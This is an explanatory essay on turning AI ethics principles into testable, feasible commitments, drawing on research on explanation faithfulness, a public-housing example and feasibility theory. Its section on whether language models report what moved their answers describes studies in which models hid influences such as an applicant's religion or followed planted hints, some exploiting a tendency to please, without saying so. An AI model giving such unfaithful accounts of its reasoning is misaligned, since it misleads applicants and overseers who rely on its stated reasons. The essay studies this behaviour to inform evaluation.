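# Can the commitment be kept? Testing AI principles against engineering limits, and the part of technical staff in the decision

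## How AI principles reach the people who build the systems

Responsible AI is the work of making AI systems meet ethical aims such as fairness, privacy, safety and accountability. Organisations usually begin with a principle, a general statement of what they value, such as fairness in their systems. A principle does not tell anyone what to build. In a commitment, the organisation goes further and states that it will or will not do something, and customers, regulators or employees may rely on that. Before engineers can build to a commitment, somebody has to turn it into requirements, conditions that a named test can show to be met or not met. At any point in this process, people may find that the commitment is not feasible, meaning that the organisation would probably fail to keep it even with a serious effort, given its means and time.

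In 2021, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team found that they had too little control over how the company's systems used data to confidently promise "we will not use X data for Y purpose". They wrote this in an internal document that the news site Motherboard reported on in April 2022. Regulators expected such promises. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and bars them from reusing it in ways incompatible with those purposes. The engineers compared Facebook's position to having poured a bottle of ink into a lake and needing to get it back into the bottle. A spokesperson denied that the document showed any breach of the rules and pointed to the company's "extensive processes and controls", but company representatives conceded to Motherboard that Facebook lacked technical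 control over every piece of data.

Four years later the promise looked more feasible. Facebook's parent company, Meta (2025), described a system named Policy Zones that enforces limits on the use of data, including its use in training AI models. An engineer attaches a label such as "messaging data" where the data enter the company's systems. Software then traces the inputs and outputs of each query or training job, and blocks the job unless its purpose is allowed and its output carries restrictions at least as strict as those on the inputs. A spam filter that learns from messaging data therefore inherits the label. Labels also spread to datasets that no longer contain anything sensitive, so engineers need a controlled way to stop them. A new label can break running products, so another tool simulates its effects in advance. All this is Meta's own account. If it is accurate, money and time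 could loosen the limit that the engineers ran into in 2021.

### The parties and the usual order of events

Five groups take part in most such cases. Leadership decides what the organisation promises and how much it will spend on keeping those promises. Legal staff compare the promises with laws and contracts. Ethics staff are the people whose job is responsible-AI work, whatever their training. Product managers decide what goes into a product and by when. Technical staff are the engineers, data scientists and researchers who build, test or run the system. The same groups matter for an internal tool, which is an AI system that an organisation's own staff use but the organisation does not sell.

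Organizations tend to make a commitment before checking whether it is feasible. Leadership publishes a principle or announces a product, product managers set a schedule, and technical staff then find out what the commitment would require. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do responsible-AI work and found several signs of this pattern. Product managers and designers who tried to plan fairness tests often underestimated the resources they needed and the technical limits. Teams had to fit their evaluations into timelines that model developers or product teams had already set. Many papers described responsible-AI work that began only just before a system's release, or after it.

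One example from 2026 is OpenAI's plan to let its chatbot produce erotic content for adults only, which the journalist Jon Keegan described in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report. The restriction depended on age-estimation software that took minors for adults 12% of the time. A policy team can write "adults only" without mentioning an error rate, but the technical staff had to work with one, and someone had to decide what rate the phrase allowed.

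Information also gets lost between the groups. Deng and colleagues found that data scientists and engineers often lack training in explaining fairness audit results to managers and compliance staff. They also found that many product managers and compliance professionals felt unprepared to turn a policy into something engineers could build.

### How the principles multiplied

From about 2016, companies, governments, universities and campaigning organisations began publishing AI principles in large numbers. *Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021) reports more than 80 sets of guidance by mid-2019. A later count by Gutierrez and Marchant in 2021, cited in *Challenges of responsible AI in practice* (Sadek, Kallina and colleagues, 2024), reached more than 600 "soft laws", or rules without legal force. The documents listed much the same values. Their authors came from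 a narrower range of places than the systems' users did. Most worked in the United States or Europe, and as of April 2019 no body based in Africa had written one of these documents.

Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that agreement on the list of principles did not produce agreement on what to build. As Sadek and colleagues report his argument, a document meant to cover every kind of AI system has to state its principles very abstractly. A word like "fairness" is then widely accepted because people can read it in different, equally correct ways, some of which conflict. Developers have to choose a reading and turn it into concrete tasks. They also have to decide, without an accepted ranking of the principles, what to do when two of them conflict, for instance when explaining a model would expose private data. They may have no training in making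 these choices.

In 2020, Morley and colleagues built a searchable typology of tools and methods that linked the five most common principles to things a designer could do. *Operationalising AI ethics* (2021) grew out of doubts about that work's assumption that practitioners knew of the ethical problems, thought them important and were looking for help. Morley and colleagues surveyed 54 practitioners and interviewed six. Of those surveyed, 91% called ethical design very important, but they understood it narrowly. While 41% said their company claimed to follow principles of privacy and security, only 7% named autonomy or solidarity. They also disagreed about who was responsible. About a quarter gave the responsibility to everyone involved in designing, developing or deploying a system, while 13% thought the executive team should bear some of it. The survey spread through social media and mailing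 lists, so it probably over-represents people who already cared about the subject.

### Lack of skill, or lack of incentive

Researchers have explained the gap between principles and practice in three main ways. The most common explanation is that the people who build systems lack the necessary skills and tools. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) says that translating principles into practice is "neither obvious nor automatic". In the literature that Deng and colleagues reviewed, some practitioners tried to make a model fair by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, although other columns can carry the same information and deleting it makes unequal results harder to detect. Balayn and others found in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then used the ones they had picked to argue that the model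 was fair. Kaur and others found in 2020 that data scientists trusted charts from interpretability tools, which are meant to show why a model gave a certain output, too much and explained away behaviour that should have worried them.

Most tools for applying AI principles assess a finished model's outputs, and few help with earlier steps such as labelling data or deciding what problem the model should solve. In the survey by Morley and colleagues, 28% of respondents said they would find ethical design specifications useful, and 13% had used any. For codes of conduct, which are less practical, the two shares were nearly equal.

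If teams break their commitments because they lack skill and tools, a team that receives good training and tools suited to its product should keep more of its commitments, even with the same deadlines, budget and managers.

Other researchers doubt this, because they think organisations mostly get the behaviour they reward. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a paper by Schiff, Rakova and others, describes an organisation as a collection of parties whose incentives may or may not favour responsible use of AI. On this view, an engineer may know how to test for bias but lack both the time to do it and the authority to act on the result. Sadek and colleagues give the example of Meta's principle of "Transparency & Control". Full control would let users avoid topics that absorb them against their own interest, but it would also reduce the time they spend looking at advertisements. Meta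 instead offered measures such as a button that explains why a post has appeared. Sadek and colleagues infer Meta's motive from what it offered, and a critic could answer that controls over topics are also hard to build.

Evidence for this explanation would be a change in behaviour that follows a change in pressure while skills stay constant. Privacy is an imperfect test. It came first in all four surveys that Deng and colleagues found comparing practitioners' priorities, and it has the strongest law behind it of any principle. But a law such as the GDPR also sets out duties in far more detail than a principle does, so it provides both an incentive and instructions. Customer demand makes a cleaner comparison. In two of the studies, from 2024 and 2025, work on explaining models won support inside companies once staff could show that customers wanted it. Staff don't learn how to explain a model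 from a customer's request, so the extra support must have come from the incentive.

### The view that principles take their meaning in practice

Both explanations assume that a principle has a settled meaning that fails to reach the people who build the systems. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, reject this assumption. They argue that talk of a "gap" to be "bridged" implies that principles and practices are separate, that one leads to the other in a straight line, and that neither changes. They did fieldwork with three start-ups that were working on their principles, and found that the start-ups revised principles and practices together, in no fixed order, and that their values shifted with time and circumstances. The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* argues that some narrowing of a value is inevitable once people act on it, so the useful questions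 are how easily they can reverse the narrowing and whether they respond when outsiders complain.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 people who design, build, assess or govern AI systems against human trafficking, including software developers, researchers, police officers and staff of civil society organisations. When a technology company falls short of its principles, commercial pressure is always a plausible cause. But people who work against trafficking mostly share a strong moral purpose, so if they still disagree about what responsible conduct requires, there must be another cause.

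Interviewees disagreed sharply about privacy. One interviewee's organisation ran a chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation. The organisation assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot had no user accounts, collected no IP addresses, reset itself after two hours of inactivity and had a quick-exit button. Another interviewee, who worked in dark-web intelligence, combined commercial, public and closed sources to find hidden exploitation, and called protecting data at all costs "kind of a hindrance to the cause". Both could have signed the same statement about privacy, but the chatbot's designers saw any trace a person leaves online as a danger to victims, while the investigator saw it as a way to find them.

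Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four moments at which an ethical concern can drop out of a project:

- **Perception.** People may not recognise the concern at all. One investigator, when asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, had almost nothing to say.
- **Judgement.** People see the concern and rank something else above it. An interviewee in commercial supply-chain software said that "we still need to drive revenue first".
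- **Action.** People want to act and cannot, or they pass the matter on. One developer wanted to work closely with the future users of a forced-labour tool, but had no resources or mandate to do so. Another held that ethics was the business of whoever applied the technology.
- **Building.** The concern enters the system in a reduced form, or the system never comes into use. The dark-web investigator's team checked its data for bias and provenance, which addressed the reliability of its results but not whether it should have gathered the data.

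A concern can also survive all four. A team building a screening tool for workers considered collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the developers decided that the photographs carried "too much risk of harm" and left them out.

These interviews support the view that meaning forms in practice, but they do not rule out the other two explanations. Skill and budget explain little of the contrast over privacy. However, the developer without resources clearly lacked support, and the team behind the screening tool credited its careful fieldwork to the "luxury of time" that a research institute allows. The study is also small, records what people said about their work rather than what they did, and includes no survivors of trafficking.

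Better evidence for this view would be teams with equal skill, time and freedom that started from the same wording and still built different systems, each for reasons its members could defend. If such teams were asked separately at the start, wrote down much the same requirements and then built to them, that would count against the view.

Commitments raise a further difficulty. The commitment "We will not use X data for Y purpose" leaves much less to settle in practice than the principle "We value privacy", and people outside the organisation may already have relied on the commitment. If an organisation lets its practice determine what its promises mean, it could explain away any broken promise by saying that it now understands the promise better.

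### What 161 studies have found

The review by Deng and colleagues is the broadest survey of this evidence, covering peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners up to August 2025. The number of papers grew from two in 2019 to 49 in 2024. Most of the research consists of conversations with practitioners: 106 studies used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some combined methods. Three studies observed people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments.

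Much has improved since 2019. In the early studies, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as part of their job, and those who tested for bias did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. Since 2023, more practitioners have described regular fairness tests, specialist posts, internal audits and documentation that counts towards their performance targets. They also use open-source fairness toolkits that developers in the early studies had often never heard of. Most of this evidence of change is weak because it compares different groups of volunteers some years apart. A study by Vaast provides stronger evidence because it interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. They also reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

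The complaints have still persisted. More than 100 of the 161 papers found that tools, guidelines and policies were too abstract to apply to real development work. More than 120 found that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. More than 120, counted separately, found that even the people responsible for the work lacked expertise or training.

More than 120 of the 161 papers report low priority and more than 120 report a lack of expertise, so at least 81, more than half, must report both. Because of this overlap, the totals do not favor one explanation over the other. Interviews can rarely show which problem caused a particular failure, but an experiment could, by changing one condition and holding the other steady.

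Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia. Most concern systems that predict or classify, so their findings may not carry over to generative AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside the companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where they expect the fast pace and high stakes to create distinct problems. All nine of the review's authors have published papers of the kind it covers, and five work at Microsoft Research, so they know the field well and have some stake in it.

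## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be tested

Suppose a housing agency uses an AI tool to decide who may join the waiting list for public housing, and promises that "people affected by this tool will be told the reasons for its decision". An engineer cannot say whether this is feasible without knowing what the agency means by "reasons". If it means that each refusal letter will cite one rule that the applicant failed, a programmer could probably arrange it in an afternoon. If it means a complete account of how a large neural network arrived at its output, nobody yet knows how to supply one. A bare principle such as "transparency" leaves even more open, so nobody can judge whether it is feasible until someone specifies what would count as keeping it.

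The Atlantic Council's *Getting from commitment to content in AI and data ethics* (2021) offers informed consent in medicine as a model for turning AI principles into requirements. Informed consent is meant to respect the patient's autonomy, and bioethicists broke it down into three conditions: the patient receives the relevant information, understands it, and decides without undue pressure. Review boards and hospital ethics committees then had to work out what each condition requires in practice, such as how much understanding is enough. The answers differ between emergency medicine and an ordinary clinic, and people are still revising them decades later. With requirements this specific, a hospital can check whether its staff have time to explain the risks of a particular procedure, whereas "respect for autonomy" is too general to test for feasibility in an emergency ward.

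### Five forms of commitment

Different commitments can be broken in different ways, so what an organisation must be able to do to keep them also differs. The housing agency could write its promise in any of five forms.

| Form | The agency's promise in this form | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban | "We will never refuse an application without giving the reasons." | One refusal without reasons |
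| Numerical threshold | "Each quarter, at least 98% of refusal letters will give every reason." | A quarter in which the share falls below 98% |
| Conditional promise | "If an audit finds that more than 2% of letters are wrong, we will stop automated refusals." | An audit finds more than 2%, and the refusals continue |
| Promise of effort | "We will make every reasonable effort to explain refusals." | Too little work, whatever the letters are like |
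| Aspiration | "We aspire to decisions that everyone can understand." | No single event; at most, dropping the aim |

An absolute ban is very hard to keep with software that makes statistical errors. A single failure breaks the ban, and tests can reveal failures but can't prove that none will ever occur. OpenAI's "adults only" restriction reads like a ban, but its error-prone age-estimation software could at best have met an error threshold.

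An agency can keep a conditional promise by not checking whether the condition has been met. If it never audits its letters, it will never find that more than 2% are wrong. It also needs to promise that a particular person will check, and how often. The evidence that an agency has kept a promise of effort is in budgets, staff hours and records of what people tried, which outsiders rarely see. Such a promise may still be the most honest kind when nobody knows whether the result is achievable. An aspiration can give staff a direction, but applicants cannot rely on it.

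Many disputes start because the organisation publishes one form of a commitment and builds to another. Most applicants would read "will be told the reasons" as a promise without exceptions, while the team building the tool may be aiming to give reasons in 98% of cases.

### From value to norm to requirement

The best-known method for turning a value into something an engineer can build is the values hierarchy, which the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed in 2013. It is a diagram with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. In *Design for values*, van de Poel (2024) describes the work as starting with deciding what the value means, before deriving norms from it. Privacy, for instance, can mean that information stays secret, that people control who receives it, or that it goes only where people would find it appropriate, such as medical data going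 to a doctor but not to an employer.

A health app would look different under each meaning of privacy. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a time. If it means control, the app needs a screen where users choose what to share and a database that records their choices. If it means appropriate flow, the designers have to establish the norms for sharing medical data first and then build them into the app.

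Once the team has settled what the value means, it writes norms, which state what respecting the value involves in this context, and then requirements, which state what to build. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) reports a lecture in which van de Poel used the example of housing for hens. The value is animal welfare. One norm is that each hen should have enough living space, and another is that hens should have laying nests. The norm about space leads to requirements such as at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

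The number 450 cannot be deduced from the idea of animal welfare, because a person could care about welfare and still think that 450 is far too little, or that space matters less than whether the birds are in distress. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, stress that the steps are not deductive, that a norm that suits one context may be irrelevant in another, and that the people concerned may dispute any of the steps. Somebody therefore has to make a judgement at each step and be ready to defend it. The diagram shows where each judgement is made, so two people who disagree about privacy may find that they agree on its meaning and differ only over a number.

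A team can also read the hierarchy from the bottom up, asking of each requirement "for the sake of what?" According to Aizenberg and van den Hoven, the requirement may be a means to the item above it, contribute to it, make it possible, or remove an obstacle to it. A requirement that does none of these probably serves some other purpose.

Designers using this method assume that the product will be made. A listener at the lecture asked whether designers who care about animal welfare should be designing battery cages at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question mattered but said his approach did not cover it. Likewise, the agency can use a values hierarchy to improve its refusal letters, but not to decide whether software should be refusing people housing.

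### The reasons for a refusal, step by step

The agency first has to decide why it owes people reasons for its decisions. The Atlantic Council suggests asking why transparency matters in the particular case, who is entitled to it, and what form would satisfy them. If the goal were public oversight, publishing the agency's rules and refusal statistics might work better than improving individual letters. In this example, the agency instead wants to treat applicants fairly, which it takes to mean that they can check a decision, correct a mistake and appeal.

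The principle suggests three norms, though it doesn't strictly imply them. The explanation should accurately describe how the agency made the decision, be understandable to the applicant, and arrive in time for the applicant to contest the refusal. Each norm is needed because an explanation could meet the other two and still be useless. For example, a clear, prompt letter that gives the wrong reason leads applicants to appeal on the wrong point.

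| Norm | Requirement | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| True to the decision | The letter gives every ground that was enough for refusal | Compare a random sample of letters with the log of rules that the application failed | 98% of letters complete and correct |
| Understandable | Applicants can say what they would have to change or dispute | Recent applicants read a letter and answer questions about it | 85% answer correctly |
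| In time to contest | The letter arrives well before the appeal deadline | Compare delivery dates with deadlines | At least 21 days left in 99% of cases |

The numbers are invented, and choosing real ones would take judgement too. At 98%, the agency accepts that one refused applicant in 50 gets a faulty letter. The number of letters it must sample to support such a figure is a separate statistical question.

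The first requirement is to state every ground for a refusal, because a single true one may not help the applicant. Under US federal rules, a family cannot get public housing if it has net assets above $100,000 or owns a suitable home. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gave a language model these rules and an application that failed on both counts. The model's explanation mentioned only the assets. It was true and cited the correct regulation, but a family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be refused again, this time because of the home.

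Arunkumar scored 141,750 explanations by 20 models, using seven sets of rules from benefit eligibility and computer access control. Because the rules are exact, a program could calculate whether changing the facts an explanation cited could reverse the decision. Where there were several grounds for refusal, changing the cited facts would not have reversed it for 37% of the explanations that fully covered a true reason. Checking whether the reasons were correct identified these failures no better than chance.

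Arunkumar also tried language models as judges. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge scored 0.97 at separating good explanations from bad, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the weakest scored only 0.67. An agency that wants to automate its test therefore has to choose both the question and the judge carefully.

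Adding one sentence that asked the model to give every rule that caused the refusal improved results for all 14 open models that had much room to improve, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The strongest commercial models already gave a way out in 92% to 99% of cases with several grounds for refusal, but averaged 84% when there were four or more. The standard instruction had asked for an explanation of two to four sentences for an audit log. In three smaller models, addressing the explanation to the applicant instead made little difference while the length limit stayed, but removing the limit as well added 10 to 25 points. Asking "for the sake of what?" would show that the limit serves whoever reads the log, not the applicant.

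The applications were synthetic, and no real applicant read the letters. Some refusals also rest on facts that nobody can reasonably tell an applicant to change, such as citizenship. A good letter would then say that no change will help, but Arunkumar did not measure whether models do this.

### When a good score measures the wrong thing

Each test in the table relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the agency cares about. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Suppose the agency tested the first norm by asking applicants whether the letter had helped them understand how it reached the decision. The survey would be cheap, and scores would rise as the writing improved. But applicants can't see how the tool works, so their answers would show how satisfied they were with the letter rather than whether it was true.

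Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran an experiment that shows how much the two can differ. They gave high-school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems with an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw one type of explanation: the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

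Participants rated the traces and summaries least helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer. They preferred explanations from a model that had not produced the answer. An agency that chose explanations by satisfaction score would therefore have picked those least connected to the process that produced the answer, although traces can also mislead.

Palod and colleagues also conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this less clearly. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of correct answers from 61% to 75%, while acceptance of wrong answers, calculated from their totals, rose by only about four percentage points. With roughly 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, the four-point rise could be due to chance.

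Training does not remove the problem, as Kaur and others had already shown in 2020 with data scientists and interpretability charts.

### Do language models report what moved their answers?

If fixed rules decide and a language model only writes the letter, the agency can check the letter against the log of reasons. If the language model reads the application and decides, there is no such log. Testers have to change the application, see whether the decision changes, and compare the result with the reasons the model gave. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) used this method on three models and two sets of questions, and found plausible explanations that left out or misstated what had affected the answers.

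*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to hiring, loans and university admissions. The researchers gave seven models pairs of applications that differed in one attribute. They counted the attribute as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions in one direction and the model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped. In one test on 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as belonging to a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped cases. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

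There is also evidence in the models' favour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that an honest explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two respects. Five other models predicted the answer to the second case, first without the explanation of the first case and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

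(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some access to their own criteria. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether four men or four women would die. It let the men die and explained that it would not take active measures, but it took active measures when the researchers swapped the sexes.

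The two studies are compatible. A factor that shifts about four decisions in 100 has little effect on how well an explanation predicts the average case, so an explanation can score well and still leave that factor out. This is a serious weakness for the housing agency, because applicants whose religion changed the decision have some of the strongest grounds for appeal.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, directly tested the reasons small open models gave for their choices. The models chose between candidates and named a fact that was missing from a rejected candidate's profile. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again. In one group of three models, this moved the choice towards the rejected candidate more than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. A second group of three showed no clear effect. The strongest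 result was that even an irrelevant sentence had more effect in the profile the model had criticised than in one it had not mentioned.

Rastogi also found eight defects in the measurement software. The largest was a rule for reading the models' replies that recorded the option the model had just rejected in 17.1% of the replies Rastogi could check. Uncorrected, this defect would have produced six significant results instead of four.

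Even with working software, the score depends on what the tester counts as an honest explanation. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) examined 10,276 cases in which 12 models had changed their answer to match a planted hint, and checked whether their reasoning acknowledged the hint. A search for set phrases found acknowledgements in 74.4% of cases. The same search backed by a panel of three language models gave 82.6%, and a single language model acting as a stricter judge gave 69.7%. The methods differed most on hints that relied on the model's tendency to please, with 97.3% for the panel method and 53.9% for the strict judge. One model ranked first by the panel method and seventh by the strict judge.

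Young attributes the disagreement to the methods measuring two different things. A model can mention a hint in passing, or it can present the hint as a reason for its answer, and only the second explains to a reader why the model gave that answer. If a team required that "reasoning must acknowledge what moved the answer in 80% of cases", the same models would pass by the panel method and fail by the other two. The requirement has to include the method of measurement, and a careful team would report results from more than one method.

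These results give the agency a reason to change the system's design rather than look for a better test. If fixed rules decide and the letter draws on their log, staff can check the first norm directly. If a language model decides, the agency can currently promise to test for hidden influences and report what it finds, but it has no good basis for promising every applicant the true reasons.

### Does a specification lose the point of the principle?

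Some critics think that turning a principle into a testable requirement does damage. Selbst and others, whom Aizenberg and van den Hoven quote, warn of a "formalism trap". They argue that no formula captures a concept like fairness, because its meaning depends on procedure and context and stays open to dispute. On this view, a team that turns fairness into a number starts to pursue the number instead of fairness.

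Software can meet a requirement and still violate the principle behind it. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, give the example of an imaginary tax office that wants unbiased software for choosing which tax returns to inspect. The office requires that the software not use ethnicity as a variable, but postal codes can stand in for ethnicity and bring the bias back. Even if the office removes those as well, a system that keeps learning may develop a bias that nobody foresaw. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, similarly expect that organisations which measure compliance only in numbers will comply superficially.

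A specification can also leave out things that nobody thought to write down. Aizenberg and van den Hoven describe a university that wants software to recommend courses. The software may match courses to grades very well, but a human adviser also builds trust with students, draws out interests they had not considered and supports them when they are anxious. Similarly, a housing officer who explains a refusal in person hears the applicant's side and may notice that the file is wrong, but none of the three requirements for the letter covers this.

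A principle binds nobody until someone specifies what it requires. A refused applicant, for example, can't appeal on the ground that the agency was insufficiently transparent, but can appeal if its letter left out one of the reasons for the refusal. The Atlantic Council calls commitments that stop at general principles "ethics washing", because no conduct would clearly violate them. Some evidence also suggests that general statements change little. In a 2018 study cited by Blanchard and colleagues, software engineering students and professional developers who had read a code of ethics did not answer questions about ethical decisions significantly differently from those who had not.

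The critics are right that a requirement never captures the whole of a value, and the tax office case shows that the missing part can be the important one. That is a good reason to keep the principle, but a weaker reason to go without a requirement, because staff who have only the principle will still build something, and nobody will be able to see how they interpreted it. The practical answer is to write the value beside the requirement and state what the requirement misses.

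### What to write down

A written requirement should therefore contain five things. For the agency's first norm, they might read as follows:

- Value served: applicants can check a refusal, correct mistakes and appeal.
- Test: each month, someone outside the team that runs the tool compares a random sample of letters with the log of failed rules. That person then reruns each application with the cited facts changed, to see whether the refusal would lift.
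- Threshold: 98% of letters give every ground, with a note of who chose the figure and why.
- Owner: the head of admissions, by name, who has the authority to suspend automated refusals.
- Known omissions: the test does not show whether the rules are fair, whether the facts on file are correct, or whether the applicant could speak to anyone.

The owner should be a person, not a department. Blanchard and colleagues review the Australian defence ministry's method for ethical AI, which assigns specific people to each ethical risk. They also warn against leaving hard ethical choices to developers who may lack the expertise, so the owner needs access to people who have it.

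The owner can use the list of omissions to decide what to monitor. If many successful appeals involve wrong facts on file, for example, the agency should also require each letter to state the facts used in the decision and explain how to correct them.

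## What it means to say that a commitment is not feasible

When an engineer reads a written requirement and says "we can't do that", they might mean that a theorem rules it out, that nobody has budgeted for it, or that management would never agree. Political philosophers have worked on a similar problem for nearly twenty years, because people dismiss proposals for governments as "not feasible" just as loosely. Their definitions apply fairly well to companies.

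### Likely to succeed, if it tries

In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) defined feasibility as a reasonable chance of success given that one tries, and applied this definition to companies and governments as well as individuals. They rejected two simpler definitions. If "feasible" meant "logically possible", brain surgery would be feasible for someone with no medical training, who might make all the right movements by luck. If it meant "likely to happen", going to his daughter's hockey game would be infeasible for a father too lazy to get up, although nothing stops him.

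Their definition splits the chance that a company keeps a promise into two parts:

chance of keeping it = chance of seriously trying × chance of success if it tries

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company will try to keep a promise, and a 90% chance that it will succeed if it tries. The promise is feasible, but customers should not count on it, because the chance that the company will keep it is only 9%.

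Estlund (2011) argues in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* that being unable to do something cancels a requirement to do it, but being unwilling does not. If a man cannot stand being in business meetings with women, his colleagues may have to plan around that, but he still has a duty not to discriminate. Similarly, a prediction that the board will never pay for a commitment does not make it infeasible.

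In harder cases, someone cannot even try. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has such a phobia of jellyfish that he cannot bring himself to enter the water to save a drowning person. He would succeed if he tried, yet many people would hesitate to call the rescue feasible. Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, therefore adds that the agent must be able to try. But Gilabert thinks selfishness usually makes an act hard or unlikely, not impossible, and a company reluctant to lose revenue looks more like a selfish person than a phobic one.

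*Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) starts from the rough idea that something is feasible if we could bring it about, and then separates hard constraints from soft ones. A hard constraint, such as a law of logic or physics, rules out an outcome whatever anyone does. A soft constraint, such as a budget or an entrenched habit, only makes success less likely, and people can loosen it over time. Hard constraints therefore determine whether an outcome is feasible at all, while soft constraints affect how feasible it is.

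Gilabert warns against using a fixed threshold to turn degrees of feasibility into a yes or no, because that hides differences between options on the same side of the threshold. An organisation deciding whether to publish a promise does need some threshold, since other people will rely on the answer, but it can also record the estimated chance of success. Promises with a 95% and a 75% chance might both pass, and customers would want to know which one they had been given.

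The estimate should also state the means and the date it assumes, because nobody can check it otherwise. For example, Meta could probably promise much more about its use of data in 2025, with Policy Zones, than Facebook's engineers could in 2021.

### Five things "we can't" may mean

| What the engineer may mean | Evidence needed | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| It is provably impossible | A proof, and a check that its assumptions hold for this system | Researchers for the proof, the system's engineers for the assumptions |
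| No known method works | A dated search of the research, and failed attempts by competent people | Technical staff and outside specialists |
| It costs too much | An estimate of money, time and lost performance, and a reason for calling it too much | Technical staff for the estimate, leadership and the people affected for the judgement |
| This organisation is not set up for it | A list of missing records, skills, tools or authority, and the time needed to supply them | Technical staff, and the managers who control budgets and roles |
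| Competitors would gain | Data on customers, prices and what rivals do | Commercial staff and economists |

Only a proof establishes a hard constraint, and the constraint covers only what was proved. For example, mathematicians have proved that some definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once except in special cases, but a team that needs to meet only one of them can ignore the result.

"No known method works" is a weaker claim and can go out of date. An engineer who says it should also say when someone last looked for one, and whether the people who tried had the skills and computing power for a serious attempt.

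A demanding option is easy to mistake for an infeasible one. Southwood points out that people drop an infeasible option from their deliberations, but should keep considering an extremely demanding one because every alternative may turn out to be more demanding. An engineer who reports "we can't" when the work would take eight people a year has therefore made a decision that someone else should make.

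People who say an organisation is not set up for something are often right, but the problem is rarely permanent. Southwood notes that even if each member of a group can contribute, they may not be able to work together in the way the task requires. For example, a database team and a model-training team may each be able to delete a user's data, while nobody has the job of passing requests from one to the other.

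The claim about competitors can mean that the company would lose sales, which is a reason not to want to keep the commitment. It can also mean that the commitment would not achieve its purpose unless rivals made it too, as Anthropic has argued about some safeguards. In that case the company can act, but might not get the result it wants. Engineers have no special knowledge of either matter.

### "We will delete your data on request"

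Suppose a company has promised to delete users' data on request, but has also trained a language model on their messages. Whether it can keep the promise depends on what "delete" means. In the strictest sense, the model must end up as if it had never been trained on the messages. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for deletion in this sense.

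The definition needs some care, because training involves chance. Two runs on identical data produce different models, so there is no single "model without the messages" to compare with. Researchers instead compare the whole range of models that each procedure could produce. Unlearning is exact if training on everything and then unlearning gives the same models, with the same probabilities, as training without the messages from the start. It is approximate if the two ranges differ by no more than a stated tolerance, τ:

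distance (models after unlearning, models retrained without the data) ≤ τ

Deleting the stored record is the easiest step, and probably the one most users have in mind, but it leaves the trained model unchanged and can miss copies. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists search indexes, caches and the long-term memories of AI agents as places where the same information may survive, and from which it can return after the model is corrected.

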